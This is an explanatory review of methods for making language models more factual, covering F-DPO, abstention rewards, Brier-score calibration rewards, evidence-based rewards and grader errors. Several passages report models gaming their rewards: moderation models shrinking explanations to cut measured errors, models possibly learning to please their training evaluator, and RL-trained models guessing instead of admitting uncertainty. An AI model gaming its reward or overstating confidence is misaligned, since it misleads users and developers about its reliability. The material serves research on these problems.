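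After balancing, the training set had 45,000 pairs. Only the preferred answer was factual in 20,000 pairs, both answers were in 15,000, and neither was in 10,000. For those last 10,000 pairs, the loss still favoured whichever false answer the original judges had preferred.

The wider margin enters the loss as

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than the starting model did, in log-odds. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra margin. Chaduvula and colleagues used $\lambda=100$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a common choice, the push from ordinary DPO falls to about 5% of its maximum when $m$ reaches 30, but with the extra margin it is still above 99%.

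The table shows the share of answers with noticeable factual errors on held-out questions from the same dataset.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
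| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, although it left the smallest Gemma model slightly worse than before training. Both changes to DPO helped. In Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the mislabelled pairs alone lowered the error rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, adding the margin alone lowered it to 3.2%, and doing both lowered it to 0.8%.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model labels as factual. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. F-DPO could also make a model overconfident. Huang and colleagues traced much of DPO's overconfidence to margins between preferred and rejected answers that grow without limit, and F-DPO keeps widening these margins long after ordinary DPO has slowed. Chaduvula and colleagues measured errors and helpfulness, but not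 calibration.

### Why a reward for right answers discourages abstention

Reinforcement learning grades the model's current answers, not pairs that someone collected in advance. The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know", as it does on a test scored by accuracy.

GRPO turns this into steady pressure against abstaining. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can barely answer. One is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess scores +0.875 relative to the group, and each of the other seven attempts scores −0.125. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight attempts is right, all the scores are zero, so the model doesn't learn to abstain even on questions it can never answer.

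Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this side effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard training that rewarded right answers could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, so that declining was sometimes the right answer, models regained much of their tendency to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

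A well-known case from a commercial system may have the same cause. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results on PersonQA, the company's own set of questions about people.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of them and o3 to 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1, but also 17 more wrong. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

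OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to the smaller model's more limited knowledge. It also said that finding the cause would take more research. OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, let alone of a particular reward. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

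Later OpenAI models were more cautious, as the SimpleQA results for GPT-5-thinking-mini showed. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 with GPT-5 on four other sets of factual questions. On average, o3 got 66.7% right and 32.7% wrong, while GPT-5 got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong. Correct answers fell by 1.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 4.4, so heavy use of reinforcement learning doesn't have to make each generation of models guess more.

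### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues propose changing only the reward. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the example with eight attempts, the average is now −0.5. Relative to that average, the right answer scores +1.5, each "I don't know" +0.5 and each wrong answer −0.5, so training makes abstention more probable. If four attempts were right and two wrong, the average would be +0.25, and training would discourage the two abstentions. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right.

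Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from the CRAG dataset, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives the results on CRAG when Llama had to answer from memory. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| Imitating the correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 29% |
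| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 43% |
| Three-valued reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy rose by less than three points, but the model stopped abstaining and the answers it gave became slightly less reliable. Imitation did worse than this reward, as expected when many of the example answers are facts the model doesn't know. With the three-valued reward, the model lost about one in thirty of its right answers but gave fewer than half as many wrong ones.

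When the model also received retrieved documents, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 48.8% to 60.3%. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of a text it is given, but it can't supply a fact the model has never seen, such as a person's birthday. With the documents, the three-valued reward gave 56.6% right answers and 19.4% wrong ones.

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $c$, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p-(1-p)>c$, or $p>(1+c)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for $c$, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. Changing this reward gives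 developers some control over how cautious the model is.

They also tried to identify in advance which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, labelled the question unknown and gave the model a point for abstaining. This didn't improve on the three-valued reward, possibly because the model's knowledge changed during training while the labels stayed the same.

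Fixed data caused a similar problem for DPO. In the tests with documents, ordinary DPO lowered the average share of wrong answers across four question sets from 54% to 51%. Three rounds of DPO with fresh pairs lowered it to 32%, but a fourth raised it to 43%. Reinforcement learning with the three-valued reward reached 19%.

### Why honest confidence can earn the most

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, with the reward

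$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q=p$. Stating the true probability therefore earns the highest possible average score, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average of 0.36 points, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

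Not every penalty for misjudged confidence has this property. If the penalty were the plain gap between $q$ and $y$, its average for the same answer would be $0.6-0.2q$. That is smallest at $q=1$, so the model would do best to claim certainty.

The reward must also not favour deliberately wrong answers stated with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated. When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so a deliberate error never increases the average reward. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails this test because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5-0.69=-0.19$, while a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with proper scoring rules whose penalty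 is bounded. It also addresses the objection from Kalai and colleagues that a model could be perfectly calibrated and always wrong, because such a model would score 0.

They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure. The last column gives the probability that the model states higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. Stating confidence at random would give 0.5.

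| Training | Right | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right. Adding the Brier term fixed much of this and lowered accuracy by about one point. The comparison is partly unequal because only the model trained with the Brier term had practised stating its confidence. But Damani and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict which of the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct, and it reached a calibration error of 0.07 and a ranking score of 0.66. Signs of likely errors were therefore detectable, but the right-or-wrong reward did not depend on whether the model reported them.

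Stated confidence helps only if the user heeds it or the developer uses it to withhold doubtful answers.

### Fewer errors because of shorter answers

A model's error count can fall without the model becoming more accurate. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models to decide whether posts broke the company's rules and to explain their decisions. The basic reward depended only on whether the final verdict matched an expert's. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content beyond the verdict.

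The measured rate of factual errors fell at the same time. Liu and colleagues concluded that this was largely an effect of length, because a shorter explanation contains fewer statements that can be wrong. Suppose that a 250-word explanation makes 25 claims, and that each has a 4% chance of being false. About 64% of such explanations contain an error. If the model makes only five claims, the share falls to 18%, although each claim is as unreliable as before. (These numbers are invented.)

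Counting errors per claim would remove this effect, but a model could then lower its error rate by making only safe, obvious claims. A fair comparison also has to count the correct and useful claims in each answer.

Instruction tuning before reinforcement learning kept the explanations in a stable format but led to more factual errors. The models produced plausible, well-organised arguments for the expected verdict, but the rules in the prompt didn't always support these arguments. So rewarding the verdict can make it more accurate without making the explanation more truthful.

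Liu and colleagues responded by adding rewards for length, format and the quality of the reasoning, which a language model judged against a written rubric. They report that this made the explanations more faithful. But the reward for reasoning relies on an unreliable judge, which verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid.

### Graders that make mistakes

The grader determines what "correct" means during training, and changing the grader can undo the effect of a well-designed reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple rules, the trained model abstained on nearly every question. It answered only 3.6% of questions wrongly, but a calculation from their figures shows that it also answered almost none correctly. A likely reason is that the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which made abstaining the safest way to avoid losing points.

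Language models used as graders can recognise different wordings, but they may grade something other than accuracy. In one example from Chaduvula and colleagues, a user asks for a guide to breaking into a government agency's encrypted communications. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied, and GPT-4o-mini gave its reply 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model refused and got 9. Neither reply contained much to check against the facts, so the grader seems to have treated compliance with a harmful request as a factual error.

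Using several graders helps reveal such problems. Wei and colleagues had three language models from different developers grade the trained model's answers on CRAG, and each marked between 18% and 20% of them wrong. The trained model's improvement therefore doesn't depend on one grader's quirks, though all three could share misconceptions.

Many claims have no quick or easy check. A compiler can reject a faulty program, but Liu and colleagues point out that nothing comparable can check the reasoning behind a moderation decision. Meta needs a couple of months to train its expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Historical explanations, legal opinions and predictions about the distant future are also hard to check, and people often want a chatbot's help with them.

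### Rewarding support by evidence

A program may be able to check whether a given document supports a claim even when nobody can easily check whether the claim is true. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check as part of the reward for models that suggest heart diagnoses from patient records or answer questions from American bar exams.

For the medical task, they compared the model's reasoning with each section of the record and with any retrieved documents. For each comparison, a separate language model estimated the probability that the text supported the reasoning and subtracted the probability that the text contradicted it. The result furthest from zero, positive or negative, became the evidence score. This score counted twice as much as agreement with the reference diagnosis or the correct output format.

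On 1,000 patients held out from training, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, improved considerably:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis score (F1, out of 100) | 37.0 | 54.5 |
| Correct and supported by the evidence | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| Wrong and contradicted by the evidence | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The gains in the Gemma 3 models were smaller. In the 12-billion-parameter version, for example, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31% to 38%. On the bar exam, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that the legal text supported rose from 33% to 68%. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 61%, well within the margin of error for a test of 173 questions.

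The model that scored the evidence during training also produced these figures. Tamo and colleagues therefore repeated the medical evaluation with an independent model. The share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose for all five models, but by 1 to 16 percentage points instead of 5 to 30. They suggest that the second evaluator's lack of medical training explains the smaller gains. Another possible explanation is that the models had partly learned to get high scores from the original evaluator.

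Rewarding only the correct diagnosis produced the highest diagnosis scores, 57.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, and somewhat improved the use of evidence. Adding a reward for using evidence improved it much more but lowered the diagnosis score by three points. Correct diagnosis and good use of evidence are related goals, but a developer may have to give up some of one to improve the other.

The diagnosis grader here was also strict. It accepted only 58% of the diagnoses that a more careful judge accepted, mostly because it missed synonyms, but 98% of those it did accept were right. Unlike the CRAG model under strict rules, these models kept answering, probably because they had to list five diagnoses and couldn't abstain.

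A more basic limit is that the method rewards agreement with the documents, whether or not they are true. If a retrieved page states that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model earns the evidence reward for repeating it. Tamo and colleagues also warn that good citations can make a wrong conclusion look authoritative.

### How far the gains carry over

Some of the improvements carry over to new questions much better than others. The F-DPO figures are averages over the seven models, and those for the three-valued reward come from Llama 3.1 8B without documents.

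| Method and measure | Questions like those in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| F-DPO, answers with noticeable errors | 22% → 12% | 3.5% → 3.1% |
| Three-valued reward, wrong answers | 45% → 16% | 56% → 22% |
| Brier term, calibration error | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested F-DPO on 805 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Errors were already rare there, which left little room for improvement, but the error rate of Qwen3-8B, which had shown the largest gain on the original dataset, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. They also report that Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The model may have become better at resisting common misconceptions, though patterns in the wording of the options can also help a model on that benchmark.

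The caution that models learned from the three-valued reward carried over better. On the three question sets that Wei and colleagues hadn't used in training, wrong answers fell by more than half and accuracy hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. The model declined only 2.7% of those problems, so it hadn't just learned to abstain whenever a question looked unfamiliar.

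Training with the Brier term improved calibration on six other sets of questions, though it remained far from perfect. Training with the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, with a calibration error of 0.46. Average accuracy on the six sets was 53% before training, 54% after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 56% after training with the Brier term, even though both rewards had raised accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 20 points. Learning to judge their own answers therefore seems to help models on new sets of questions more readily than learning to answer correctly does.

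When Damani and colleagues instead trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy on trivia, science and common-sense questions rose only marginally with either reward. Brief instruction tuning before training with the Brier reward gave the best calibration on mathematics, but accuracy on the other questions dropped considerably. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks increased the number of confident errors on trivia.

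These experiments mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and questions with short answers. For most of these questions, the true answer is also the most common one, so the results don't show whether the models learned to track the truth or to produce the common answer.

To test whether rewarding correctness makes models track it, researchers could train several copies of a base model whose pretraining text is public, using the same questions and number of steps for each. One copy would learn from people's preferences. Three others would each learn from a different correctness reward, either a right-or-wrong reward, a three-valued reward or a reward with a Brier term. A control copy would earn points for giving the most common answer in the pretraining text, whether or not it is true. The training questions would include popular misconceptions about law and history. The test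 would cover misconceptions about medicine and physics, true statements that sound like myths, questions with no answer, and requests for long explanations. People with access to sources would check the answers without knowing which copy produced them, and would compare answers of similar length.

The copies trained for correctness would have learned something general about truth if they rejected medical myths that the control repeated and still accepted true statements that sound like myths. An improvement over the control only on law and history would mean they had learned the answers to one set of questions.
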